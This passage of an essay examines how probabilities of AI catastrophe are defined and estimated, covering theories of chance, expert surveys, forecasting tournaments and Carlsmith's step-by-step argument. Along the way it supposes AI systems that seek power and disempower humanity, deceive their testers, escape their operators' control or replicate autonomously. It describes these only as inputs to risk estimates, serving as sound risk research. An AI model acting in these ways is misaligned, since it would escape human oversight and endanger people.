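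One objection is that the engineers had objective probabilities and AI researchers do not. Price thinks this is a difference of degree. The engineers had no large statistical trials, and risk managers often have to use imprecise, contested probabilities drawn from expert opinion. He sees no alternative to using them when doing nothing is itself one of the options. But the difference is substantial, because the engineers had designed the system whose failure they predicted, as Price acknowledges.

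Another objection to Price's principle is that it could forbid almost anything that someone claims might cause a sufficiently terrible harm, however improbable the harm is. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI catastrophe are far from tiny. That will not persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who think those probabilities are worthless. Price's principle lowers the threshold of probability at which a risk deserves attention, but someone still has to give a reason for thinking the risk is above that threshold. When the threshold is very low, a fairly weak reason may be enough.

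Price and his opponents both argue that the burden of proof should be unequal because some mistakes do more harm than others. Drawing on the philosopher Heather Douglas, Price contrasts an emergency room with a criminal court. Doctors treat many healthy people as possible heart attack patients to avoid missing real ones, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Price treats AI risk like a possible heart attack, while Narayanan and Kapoor treat restricting AI more like convicting a defendant.

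The right comparison depends on the policy. Price was criticising an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering, and he wanted researchers to study long-term and short-term dangers together. Such research doesn't require anyone to give up any freedom. A government can therefore set a low bar for funding research and a much higher one for banning a technology.

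### Judgements that institutions can use

Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, thinks it is a mistake to dismiss estimates of extinction because they are subjective. In 2026 she suggested setting that argument aside and looking for numbers that existing institutions would accept. Investors cannot calculate a company's chance of going bankrupt in a given month from how often it has done so before, but they do not dismiss the possibility as speculation. They study the company and guess, and the market turns their guesses into a price that other people act on. Grace asks what other ways a society has of turning subjective judgements into ones that its institutions accept.

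Markets cannot directly price the risk of extinction, because nobody could collect on the bet. They might price the risk of smaller AI disasters if companies were liable for the damage and had to insure against it. Jury trials suggest another way to justify decisions to the public. Many people accept a verdict, even though no formula produces it, because both sides have put their case to jurors who have nothing to gain from the result. A panel that heard evidence on AI in this way might satisfy some of the demand for public justification, but a fair procedure would not make up for the lack of evidence behind its estimate.

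The Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *Not Even Wrong* recommends that institutions not use p(doom) at all. Its main objection is that no outcome could show such an estimate to be wrong. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 30% can say that a good outcome fell within the other 70%, and that a catastrophe fell within the 30%. The same is true of a 30% forecast for a single election, but an election forecaster makes many forecasts, and her record can show that she is badly calibrated.

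Cosmos Institute would rather have researchers test narrower claims, such as whether a certain kind of training makes AI models deceptive. During the covid pandemic, researchers used hospital data in models that could be checked against actual deaths. Nobody has a comparable model that connects laboratory findings about deception to a probability of extinction, so the essay argues that reducing those findings to one number adds nothing. It points out that governments prepare for pandemics without a headline probability and could deal with AI the same way, by starting with cheap and reversible measures and setting thresholds for observable harms.

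Thresholds do not solve the problem of the missing model, however. A government that promises to act once AI models deceive their testers in a certain share of trials must think that such deception raises the probability of catastrophe enough to justify acting. Cosmos Institute also concedes that findings of this kind do not by themselves determine how to divide spending between AI safety and pandemics. The official who sets the budget still has to weigh the two dangers, and her reasoning is harder for others to check if she never states a probability.

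## Is there an objective chance of AI catastrophe?

An official who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 10% may mean it as an estimate of an objective chance. Whether such a chance exists depends on what chances are, and philosophers disagree about that. Saunders, in *What is Probability?*, asks what physical facts make a claim about chance true, and why people's credences should follow those facts. The main theories of chance differ on both questions and have different implications for an event that can happen only once.

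### Frequencies and propensities

On the frequency theory, the simplest theory of chance, an outcome's chance is the proportion of similar trials in which it happens in the long run. The proposed reference classes for AI catastrophe, meaning the sets of events we might count as similar, give very different proportions. Almost every species that has ever lived is extinct, but no industrial revolution has wiped out humanity. On this theory, the chance of AI catastrophe is therefore either undefined or different for each reference class.

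Humanity has never gone extinct, but if it had, nobody would be here to examine the record. Some authors think this makes the historical record misleadingly reassuring. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the anthropic shadow*, argues that it isn't misleading. Even if he is right, nobody had built an AI system capable of causing a catastrophe during the period the record covers, so it contains no relevant trials.

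Saunders finds problems with equating chances with frequencies, even for coins. The frequency in a short run of tosses may not match the chance, and nobody can complete an infinite run. Mathematicians can prove that the frequency in a long run will very probably be close to the chance, but "very probably" is itself a claim about probability, so we can't use the proof to define probability. It is also unclear why a long-run frequency should determine what someone expects on the next toss.

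Karl Popper wanted a theory of chance that applied to single events, so he proposed that a chance is a propensity, a tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. On this view, today's AI companies, their systems and the governments that regulate them might together have a tendency of some strength towards catastrophe, even though it could happen only once. Saunders objects that Popper never managed to explain in physical terms what such a tendency is. A coin's symmetry, for example, does not fix its chance of landing heads, because someone who threw it in the right way could get whichever result she wanted.

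The objection is more serious for AI than for coins. We can at least test a claim about a coin's propensity by tossing it again, but nobody can rerun the twenty-first century. A forecaster who says that the world has a 10% propensity for AI catastrophe is only restating her credence unless she can point to something about the world that makes the propensity 10% rather than 20%.

### Lewis's best system

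Lewis thought the laws of nature belong to the system of truths that best summarises everything that ever happens, balancing simplicity against informativeness. If the best system includes probabilities, those are the chances. A half-life is a short summary of when an enormous number of atoms decay, so it belongs in the system. On this theory, an event can have a chance even if it has never happened before, as long as the laws cover it.

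If the fundamental laws of physics are probabilistic, then together with the complete physical state of the world today they determine a chance for every future event, including AI catastrophe. That chance might well be far from both 0 and 1, because tiny random events can be amplified over the years until they change the weather, who meets whom and who is born.

The main objection to relying on this chance is that nobody could calculate it, because that would require knowing the exact state of everything that could affect the outcome. A forecaster would have to estimate the chance from what she knows about AI companies and their systems, and she could form a credence from the same evidence without believing that the chance exists.

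The fundamental laws may not be probabilistic. Some versions of quantum mechanics are deterministic, meaning the complete state of the world at one time allows only one future. Saunders notes that the observed statistics may be consistent with a deterministic theory.

### If the only chances are 0 and 1

Popper and Lewis held that in a deterministic world every event has a chance of 0 or 1. *Emergent Chance* (List and Pivato, 2015) calls this the orthodox view. On this view, any other probability reflects somebody's lack of information.

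If D is the proposition that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, Lewis's formula for an unknown chance then becomes:

P(D) = P(Ch(D) = 1) × 1 + P(Ch(D) = 0) × 0 = P(Ch(D) = 1)

Under the principal principle, a person's credence in catastrophe should therefore equal her credence that its chance is 1. If her p(doom) is 10%, she should be 10% confident that the present state of the world already guarantees a catastrophe. This doesn't help her find the number, because she can't decide how confident to be that catastrophe is guaranteed without deciding how confident to be that it will happen.

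The physicists who built the first atomic bomb faced a question of this kind when they worried that a nuclear explosion might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth (Häggström, 2025, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*). Most of them thought it probably would not, but because the stakes were so high, three of them studied the problem more closely. Their report is dated 1946, after the first test in July 1945. They found ignition very unlikely, but recommended further work because their argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

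As Häggström says, we now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited. Physical law ruled out ignition, so the chance was always 0. Yet it was reasonable for the physicists to have some credence in ignition and to check their calculations, and they would have been reckless to run the test without checking. A person may therefore need to act on a credence between 0 and 1 even when she is certain that the chance is either 0 or 1.

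Häggström compares the report on whether nitrogen in the air would burn in a chain reaction with the one OpenAI published when it released GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to replicate itself and gather resources autonomously, but called for further research. The comparison is partly sound, because what a finished model can do is partly a settled fact that researchers may fail to discover. But people can still change how they build and control AI, while no policy could have changed whether the nitrogen would burn.

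### Chances at a higher level

Many philosophers think there can be chances between 0 and 1 even if determinism is true. Barry Loewer's version of this view draws on statistical mechanics, the theory that explains heat in terms of molecules. Many different arrangements of molecules would look like an ice cube in warm water. The ice melts because nearly all of these arrangements, by the theory's standard weighting, lead to its melting. If we apply the same method to the whole world, we can give AI catastrophe a probability based on today's large-scale facts.

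Carl Hoefer and Roman Frigg have suggested that Lewis's best system could include probability rules from several sciences. Their examples, quoted by List and Pivato, include physics, genetics, engineering and meteorology. A rule about how often companies lose control of AI systems might then belong in the best system, if there were enough such failures for it to summarise. But the best system covers all of history, including the future. If AI ended human history next year, there might be too few failures to support any rule, so whether the catastrophe has an objective chance could depend on whether it happens.

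List and Pivato give a formal account of how chance can exist at one level of description and not at another. Suppose an accurate description of today's companies, governments and AI systems fits ten possible arrangements of particles. Each arrangement has only one possible future, so there is no chance at the level of particles. Three of the arrangements lead to catastrophe and seven do not. The same history, described at the level of companies and governments, can therefore continue with or without a catastrophe, and laws at that level may give each continuation a probability.

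List and Pivato argue that chance and ignorance are distinct at every level, in answer to the objection that this probability merely reflects our ignorance of the particles. Someone who doesn't know whether a coin is loaded is ignorant of a large-scale fact. If she learns that the coin is fair, she is no longer ignorant of that fact, but there is still a chance that the coin will land heads.

Even if this is right, the three arrangements out of ten imply a 30% chance of catastrophe only if every arrangement has equal weight, and something must justify that weighting. Statistical mechanics has a standard way of weighting arrangements of molecules, which physicists have tested on gases and ice cubes, but nobody has tested it on the behaviour of governments.

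List and Pivato also require that the laws at a given level determine the chances at that level, and that exact duplicates of a situation have the same chances. A coin toss seems to meet both conditions, but no known laws of AI development yield a probability of catastrophe. *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* offers a related test: we have good reason to believe in something if our best explanations need it and it fits with the rest of science. The chance of rain plausibly passes this test, but a chance of AI catastrophe does not yet, because no successful theory depends on one.

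An AI catastrophe is more like a political crisis than a coin toss. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". She thinks our best theories of political systems might recognise this as an objective chance, even if the particles involved obeyed deterministic laws. But they might instead treat it as Kennedy's credence. We can't tell which it was from the number alone, and would need a theory of such crises to find out.

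Greaves points out that there are many levels above microphysics, including chemistry, biology, psychology and the social sciences, and it is unclear which one should determine the chance. An AI catastrophe might have a 10% chance given the strategies of companies and governments, but a 40% chance given both those strategies and the internal workings of their AI systems. Handfield and Wilson (2014) accept that there is a range of chances, each relative to a body of possible evidence, and that chances based on more detailed evidence take priority. On their view, a person who knows how the systems work should use the 40% figure. In a deterministic world, though, the most detailed possible evidence would give a chance of 0 or 1.

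In *Blocking an Argument for Emergent Chance*, Kinney (2021) objects that an influential argument for higher-level chances depends on a particular way of grouping detailed events into broader ones. He proposes another way, which blocks the argument. He also claims that his method makes better sense of the miners problem and of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group is reversed when the groups are combined. If Kinney is right, defenders of higher-level chances would need another argument, though such chances could still exist.

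### When the outcome depends on decisions

Any chance of AI catastrophe depends partly on decisions that nobody has made yet. Suppose the chance is 1% if a minister requires a safety test and 9% if she does not. The overall chance is:

Ch(D) = 0.01 × Ch(test) + 0.09 × Ch(no test)

If there is a 75% chance that she will require the test, the overall chance of catastrophe is 3%. If there is a 25% chance that she will require it, the overall chance is 7%. In both cases the test would reduce the chance of catastrophe by eight percentage points, so the overall chance is no more useful to her than a single p(doom). Bradley's Choice from Chance instead uses the chance given each option.

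It is also odd for her to rely on the chance of her own decision. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, explores the idea that just before a genuine choice, every option has the same chance, because otherwise the choice wouldn't be fully the chooser's own. He does not claim to have established this, but argues that it would solve a problem in decision theory. If the idea is right, the overall chance of catastrophe is 5%. But if we divided "require the test" into testing by a government laboratory and testing by a university, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe, she would have three options and the overall chance would fall to about 3.7%, even though nothing about the danger had changed.

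A published estimate can also change the chance of catastrophe by influencing decisions. Suppose the minister will require the test only if a trusted forecaster puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 5% or more. If she publishes a figure of 5% or above, the test goes ahead and the chance is 1%. If she publishes a lower figure, there is no test and the chance is 9%. Any overall figure she publishes will therefore be wrong, but she could accurately publish the chance with the test and the chance without it.

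The chance of catastrophe given one decision still depends on what others decide. For this reason, Häggström warns against judging each AI release separately. If every release had an independent 2% chance of destroying humanity, 35 releases would more likely than not destroy it. A company that considers 2% acceptable for one release may therefore follow a policy with a far higher chance of catastrophe. Before asking for "the" chance, a minister has to say whether she means the chance given one release or given a policy of continued releases.

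A conditional probability may also fail to measure what a policy would achieve. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that governments tend to require tests when it is hard:

| | Hard to control | Easy to control |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a government requires the test | 80% | 20% |
| Probability of catastrophe with the test | 10% | 1% |
| Probability of catastrophe without it | 20% | 2% |

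The test halves the probability of catastrophe in both cases. Yet the probability of catastrophe is 8.2% given that a government requires the test and only 5.6% given that it does not, because a requirement is evidence that AI is hard to control. This is Simpson's paradox, and someone who judged the test by these conditional probabilities would conclude that it does harm.

Greaves discusses an operation called imaging that avoids the mistake. We ask what would happen if the test took place, leaving unchanged whatever the test would not affect, rather than what we should believe on learning that it takes place. In the example, AI remains equally likely to be hard or easy to control, so the probability of catastrophe is 5.5% with the test and 11% without it.

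### Evidential probability and expert opinion

Greaves needs probabilities for a different purpose, to define an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Microphysical chances would not work for this if the laws of physics are deterministic. Everything that will happen would then have a chance of 1 from the start, so no event, not even extinction, could reduce the expected value of the future.

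One alternative to objective chance is evidential probability, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a proposition. If a person's evidence supports AI catastrophe to degree 0.1, their credence in it should normally be 0.1, whether or not catastrophe has an objective chance. Evidential probability can therefore serve as a standard for belief, as chance does. Unlike chance, it depends on the evidence, so it changes as the evidence changes and may differ between people with different evidence.

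Greaves uses an imaginary dictatorship to show how evidential probability and higher-level chance can differ. A regime takes over the world and uses advanced AI to make its rule permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else reasonably hopes to overthrow it. Their evidence gives recovery a fair probability, although the higher-level chance of recovery is close to zero. When they eventually learn the truth, their evidential probability of recovery collapses, but the catastrophe happened earlier, when the regime took over.

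A definition based on higher-level chances handles this case easily. Greaves gets the same result with evidential probabilities by using imaging, since discovering that the regime is permanent would not make it permanent. She leans towards evidential probabilities because it is awkward to decide which level of chance to use, but she doesn't think the choice between the two definitions is clear.

She also rejects a proposal to measure humanity's potential by how well the future would go if humanity followed the best possible policy. We worry about many catastrophes because we do not expect people to follow that policy. The probability of AI catastrophe under ideal policies is worth knowing, but it leaves out much of the danger that actual governments have to manage.

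An official cannot simply look up an evidential probability. Greaves accepts that people may find it difficult to work out what their evidence supports, and that a body of evidence may not single out one rational credence. Two forecasters who have read the same papers can give different figures and each claim that the evidence supports their own. If there were a single correct figure, at least one of them would be wrong, but the official still would not know which.

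She might instead defer to an expert. The rule would resemble the principal principle, with the expert's credence in place of the chance:

P(D | the expert's credence in D is x) = x

Weather forecasters often earn this sort of trust. But while a known chance should override any other admissible evidence, an expert's estimate need not, because an official may have evidence that the expert has overlooked. When experts disagree, the official also has to decide how far to trust each of them.

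*BSPS's Correlation, Causation, and Choice* gives an example of how evidence can shift that trust. Either Jim or Kim has correctly identified the chances for both the weather in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai. Jim gave rain in New Orleans a much higher chance than Kim did, so if it rains there, an observer should trust him more about Shanghai too.

An official could use the same reasoning with two AI experts. Suppose she is sure that one of them knows the chances, and she initially trusts them equally. The first gives a laboratory result a chance of 80% and catastrophe a chance of 20%, while the second gives 20% and 1%. If the result occurs, her trust in the first expert should rise from 50% to 80%, and her credence in catastrophe from 10.5% to 16.2%. This assumes that whichever expert is right about the laboratory result is also right about catastrophe. Both could be wrong, and they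 must be wrong about catastrophe if it has no objective chance.

Saunders considers the view that rational people should defer to science by accepting the chances given by the best scientific theories. He thinks this view may be right, but that it doesn't explain why credences should follow chances. The view is also hard to apply to AI catastrophe, because no established theory gives a chance of it.

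### The Doomsday Argument

If we assume that extinction has a known chance, the principal principle can settle the dispute over the Doomsday Argument, which is meant to show that humanity is likely to die out much sooner than the known risks suggest. *Doomsday and objective chance* (Thomas 2021) examines an example in which humanity has a 50% chance of dying out early, after 100 billion people have lived, and a 50% chance of surviving until 100 quadrillion have. A person learns that she is the 70 billionth human born. How confident should she be that humanity will die out early?

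Supporters of the argument reason as though she were picked at random from everyone who will ever live. If humanity dies out early, the probability of being the 70 billionth person is one in 100 billion. If it survives, the probability is one in 100 quadrillion, which is a million times smaller. Starting from even odds, she should become about 99.9999% confident that humanity will die out early.

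Thomas argues that her credence should be 50%. In his version of the principal principle, a person should match her credences to known chances if she knows who she is and where she is in history, as people ordinarily do. She learns this from her birth number, so she should match her credence to the chance *after* learning it. Thomas accepts that before learning it, she should have been almost certain that humanity would survive. He doesn't find this troubling, because someone with no idea who or when she was would be in such a strange position that we have no reliable intuitions about it.

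He reaches the same conclusion about a well-known puzzle involving a woman called Beauty. Researchers toss a fair coin and wake her on Monday if it lands heads, or on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. Once she learns it is Monday, she knows where she is in time and should have a credence of one half in heads. When she wakes, before she learns what day it is, she should give equal credence to the three possibilities (heads and Monday, tails and Monday, tails and Tuesday), so her credence in heads should be one third.

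Bostrom (2001) noted an apparent conflict between the principal principle and the assumption that people should reason as if they were randomly selected. Dieks (2007) argues that the Doomsday Argument concerns only how probabilities shift, and that their values must come from experience.

Thomas admits that his view has an uncomfortable consequence in a very large universe. Suppose that 100 billion people will live if humanity dies out early, and that the 100 quadrillion who will live if it survives will consist of a million widely separated copies of those 100 billion. A person can't tell which copy she belongs to. On his view, she should be almost certain that humanity will survive, although the chance is still 50%.

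If someone knew that AI catastrophe had a 10% chance, Thomas's argument would give her a reason not to raise her credence above 10% just because she was born early among all the humans who might ever live. The argument does not supply the 10% figure, or the 50% in his own example. It can also apply without objective chances. If she judges early and late extinction equally likely, and that judgement already takes account of her place in history, she should not revise it because of when she was born.

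### What would settle the question

Philosophers would need to agree on whether the probabilities in higher-level sciences are chances, and if so, which level's probabilities people should use. Proof that physics is indeterministic would show that AI catastrophe has a fundamental chance, at least on Lewis's theory, but it would not help anyone estimate that chance. Estimating it would require a theory of how AI systems and the institutions around them behave.

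Researchers could begin to test such a theory on smaller failures, such as AI systems escaping their operators' control. If it correctly predicted how often these failures happen under different safeguards, and continued to do so when companies built new kinds of systems, that would be good evidence for probabilistic laws at that level. If failure rates instead changed unpredictably with every new generation of AI, there would be little reason to believe in a stable chance of catastrophe at that level. The theory would also need a second set of laws to connect the smaller failures to extinction, and these would be much harder to test.

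Someone who maximises expected utility using her own credences can act without knowing whether there is an objective chance of AI catastrophe. The answer matters slightly more to a defender of imprecise credence, because a well-supported limit on the chance would narrow the range of probabilities she has to consider.

Whether AI catastrophe has an objective chance matters most to people who think objective chances should guide action, because they need another rule if it has none. If the chance is 0 or 1 and nobody knows which, they can advise a minister only by weighting the two possibilities by her credences.

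Those who want governments to justify their policies publicly need more than the existence of an objective chance, because a minister cannot justify restrictions to the people she restricts by citing a chance that nobody can demonstrate. She could cite a well-tested theory, whether or not philosophers agreed that its probabilities were chances.

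## How well grounded the published estimates are

No tested theory gives a probability of AI catastrophe, so every published figure starts with somebody's judgement. Researchers get these judgements by surveying experts, running panels of forecasters, or dividing the route to catastrophe into steps and assigning a probability to each.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, contains its newest results, from answers given in December 2024. AI Impacts asked the researchers how probable it was that future advances in AI would lead to human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

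The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey. The mean is higher because a minority gave large figures. Across three versions of the question, 26% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 25%.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the same question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in 2023. The median then doubled while the mean hardly moved, so opinion may have shifted much less than the two medians suggest. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of respondents change their minds. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to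 an outcome as bad as extinction. In 2024 the share was 51%.

AI Impacts sent its invitations to 19,874 email addresses. About one person in ten replied, and nobody knows what the others would have said. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. That could push the answers either way, since optimists may expect powerful AI sooner but worry about it less. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the wording of an earlier round, arguing that a question about extinction already promotes the idea that AI might cause it. Respondents could answer zero, but the objection has some force because a question's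 wording can greatly affect the answers.

In the 2024 survey, researchers gave 2042 as the median year by which machines would have an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 as the year by which it would be possible to automate every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so it is hard to see why the second date should be 56 years later. The definitions differ somewhat, but AI Impacts' researchers cannot fully explain the gap. If experts can give such different dates for nearly the same development, their 10% estimate may be just as sensitive to wording.

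The 10% is also ambiguous because the question has no deadline and combines extinction with disempowerment. One person's 10% might be all extinction, while another's might be 1% for extinction and 9% for a future in which people survive without power.

Individual researchers' estimates are even harder to compare. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% but gave no time period, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Reporting can also change an estimate. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives Hubinger's estimate as more than 10% "within the next decade", but the summary above it uses "this decade", which makes the deadline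 about six years earlier.

People who speak publicly about the danger are not a random sample either. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Irving was one of twelve current and former AI company staff interviewed by the nonprofit Palisade Research, which found people through its own contacts and accepts that they are unrepresentative. Selection can have a large effect. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a version of the AI Impacts question beforehand, the mean answer was 50.5%, though they had also changed the wording to ask about AI development that continued "unimpeded".

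Other figures that look alarming concern much smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, and a single severe hurricane can cost that much. The 272 experts surveyed judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% probability of such an outcome by 2030.

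*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question and compares their answers with those of the researchers surveyed in 2023. The models learned from text that people wrote, much of it probably about these estimates, so their agreement shouldn't count as 241 further opinions.

### The tournament and its successors

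A forecasting panel gives people more time and more precise questions than a survey does. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-term questions, and experts on various dangers. Participants read background material, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another, with money at stake.

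The institute now runs a continuing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked how probable it was that AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes. It asked this once on the supposition that AI progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and once on the supposition that progress is rapid and AI comes to match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median forecasts from the tournament and the newer panel are:

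| Forecasters | Outcome caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Over 10% of people die | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | Over 10% of people die | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
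| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the 2026 figures, experts' estimates depend heavily on how fast AI improves. Suppose a person adopted the 2026 medians as her own credences and thought slow and rapid progress equally likely, with nothing in between. Her credence in such a catastrophe by 2100 would be 6%, and by 2030 it would have moved to about 2% if progress had been slow or about 10% if it had been rapid. The institute says that comparing the two scenarios only partly isolates the danger of rapid progress. A world in which AI advances quickly may also differ in other ways, such as how well governments cope. The 2026 figures are not evidence that experts have become less worried since 2022, because the panels had different members and the newer forecasts are conditional.

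The medians don't show how widely the estimates varied. Among the 88 superforecasters in the tournament, the highest estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. AI experts disagreed less about 2100, but their estimates for the next few years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, according to titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*.

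Discussion did little to reduce the disagreement. Few participants in the tournament changed their minds, even among the most active. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller, later project with people chosen for their opposing views. The concerned group and the sceptics were about 20 percentage points apart on existential catastrophe by 2100, and neither moved substantially towards the other. They were much closer on whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics' median probability was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. So part of their dispute is about how soon and how badly things might go wrong, rather than whether AI is dangerous at all.

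Forecasters may also be unsure which number matches what they believe. In a survey connected with the tournament, 912 college graduates gave a median probability of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The institute later showed people from the same group the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

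titotal explains the fall by anchoring, the tendency of a guess to stay close to whatever number a person has just seen. It is tempting to conclude that the lower answer is the honest one, but the lightning example may have pulled people down just as percentages may have pulled them up. Experts have thought about the question for longer, and may be harder to influence. But the tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, of which four were exactly 5%, so the experts had an anchor too.

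### Why nobody can win by predicting extinction

When two groups of forecasters disagree, we can compare how often each has been right. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply, so that about 30% of the events to which she gives a probability of 30% happen. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated, even though her forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

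Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, reward forecasters for distinguishing more likely events from less likely ones. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and one forecaster gives a 30% probability of rain every day. A second forecaster gives 60% on two days out of five and 10% on the others. Both are calibrated, but the first has an average squared error of 0.21 and the second has a lower one, 0.15.

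Scoring works because a forecaster can gain or lose whichever way the event turns out. With extinction she can only lose. If humanity is still here in 2100, a forecast of 10% has a squared error of 0.01, a forecast of 1% has an error of 0.0001, and a forecast of zero has none. If humanity has died out, nobody will be left to work out the scores. A forecaster who cared only about her record would therefore announce zero, whatever she believed. (Permanent disempowerment might leave survivors, though they would probably have other things on their minds.)

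Survival would also be very weak evidence about who had been right. Suppose we trust two forecasters equally, and one puts the probability of extinction by 2100 at 10% while the other puts it at 0.1%. The first then gives survival a probability of 90%, and the second gives it 99.9%. If humanity survives, our trust in the second should rise from 50% to just under 53%.

The tournament's organisers tried to get round this problem by paying people to predict what other participants would forecast. This gives everyone a reason to understand the opposing side, and the organisers can pay out long before 2100. But it rewards people for matching the group even when the group is wrong, so if a whole group starts from the same mistaken 5%, each member does best by predicting 5%.

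Answers to questions of this kind are also easy to misread. In the newer panel, one question was about what other panellists would later judge to have happened, but the institute at first reported the answers as ordinary probabilities. It corrected its report after critics, including titotal, pointed this out, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

### What short-term accuracy can show

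No one would be alive to check a correct forecast of human extinction, but forecasters can still build a track record on other questions. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's short-term questions and found no meaningful relationship between experts' accuracy on them and their estimates of long-term risk. Experts who feared AI and those who did not had made very similar predictions about the next few years. Members of the public who did better on the short-term questions tended to give lower estimates of existential risk.

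Almost all the forecasters underestimated progress in AI itself. In 2022 the institute asked them how well AI systems would do on three standard tests by mid-2025, and whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by then. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

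AI researchers have been revising their expectations in the same direction. The median year by which they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2042 in the 2024 survey.

This is a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' views about the speed of AI progress, and so to raise estimates that depended on slow progress, but it doesn't settle how far to raise them. Suppose a forecaster gave a 20% probability to anyone building AI powerful enough to cause extinction by 2100, and a 2% probability to extinction if they did. Her overall estimate was 0.4%. If the recent record persuades her to raise the 20% to 80%, her estimate becomes 1.6%. It cannot go above 2% unless she also raises her probability that such AI would cause extinction, and results at a mathematics olympiad are little evidence about that.

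The 2026 panel's conditional forecasts support this. The median expert's estimate for 2100 was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. That difference is large, but far too small to explain why some people's estimates are a million times higher than others'.

### Splitting the argument into steps

Instead of guessing the probability of catastrophe all at once, a forecaster can estimate the parts of an argument for it. The best-known attempt is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which estimates the risk by 2070. Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

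| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People are able to build AI systems that make and carry out plans at an advanced level | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but are still attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| They end up disempowering nearly all of humanity | 40% |
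| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

A reader can see where she disagrees with Carlsmith, which she could not do with only a final figure of 10%. But multiplication magnifies small errors if they all go the same way. titotal cites the election forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him a 50% chance of surviving each. The product is a little under 2%, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived three stages has proved stronger than he looked, so his chance at the fourth should be well above his chance at the first. If the right figure for each stage had been 80%, the product would have been 26%.

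*AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, starts from survival rather than catastrophe. It describes four ways for humanity to survive: scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research that would make it so, powerful AI has goals that do not lead it to destroy us, or people can reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy us. On their account, AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. Someone who gives each story a 50% chance, assuming that the ones before it have failed, has a p(doom) of 0.5⁴, about 6%. If she gives each only 10%, her p(doom) is 0.9⁴, about 66%.

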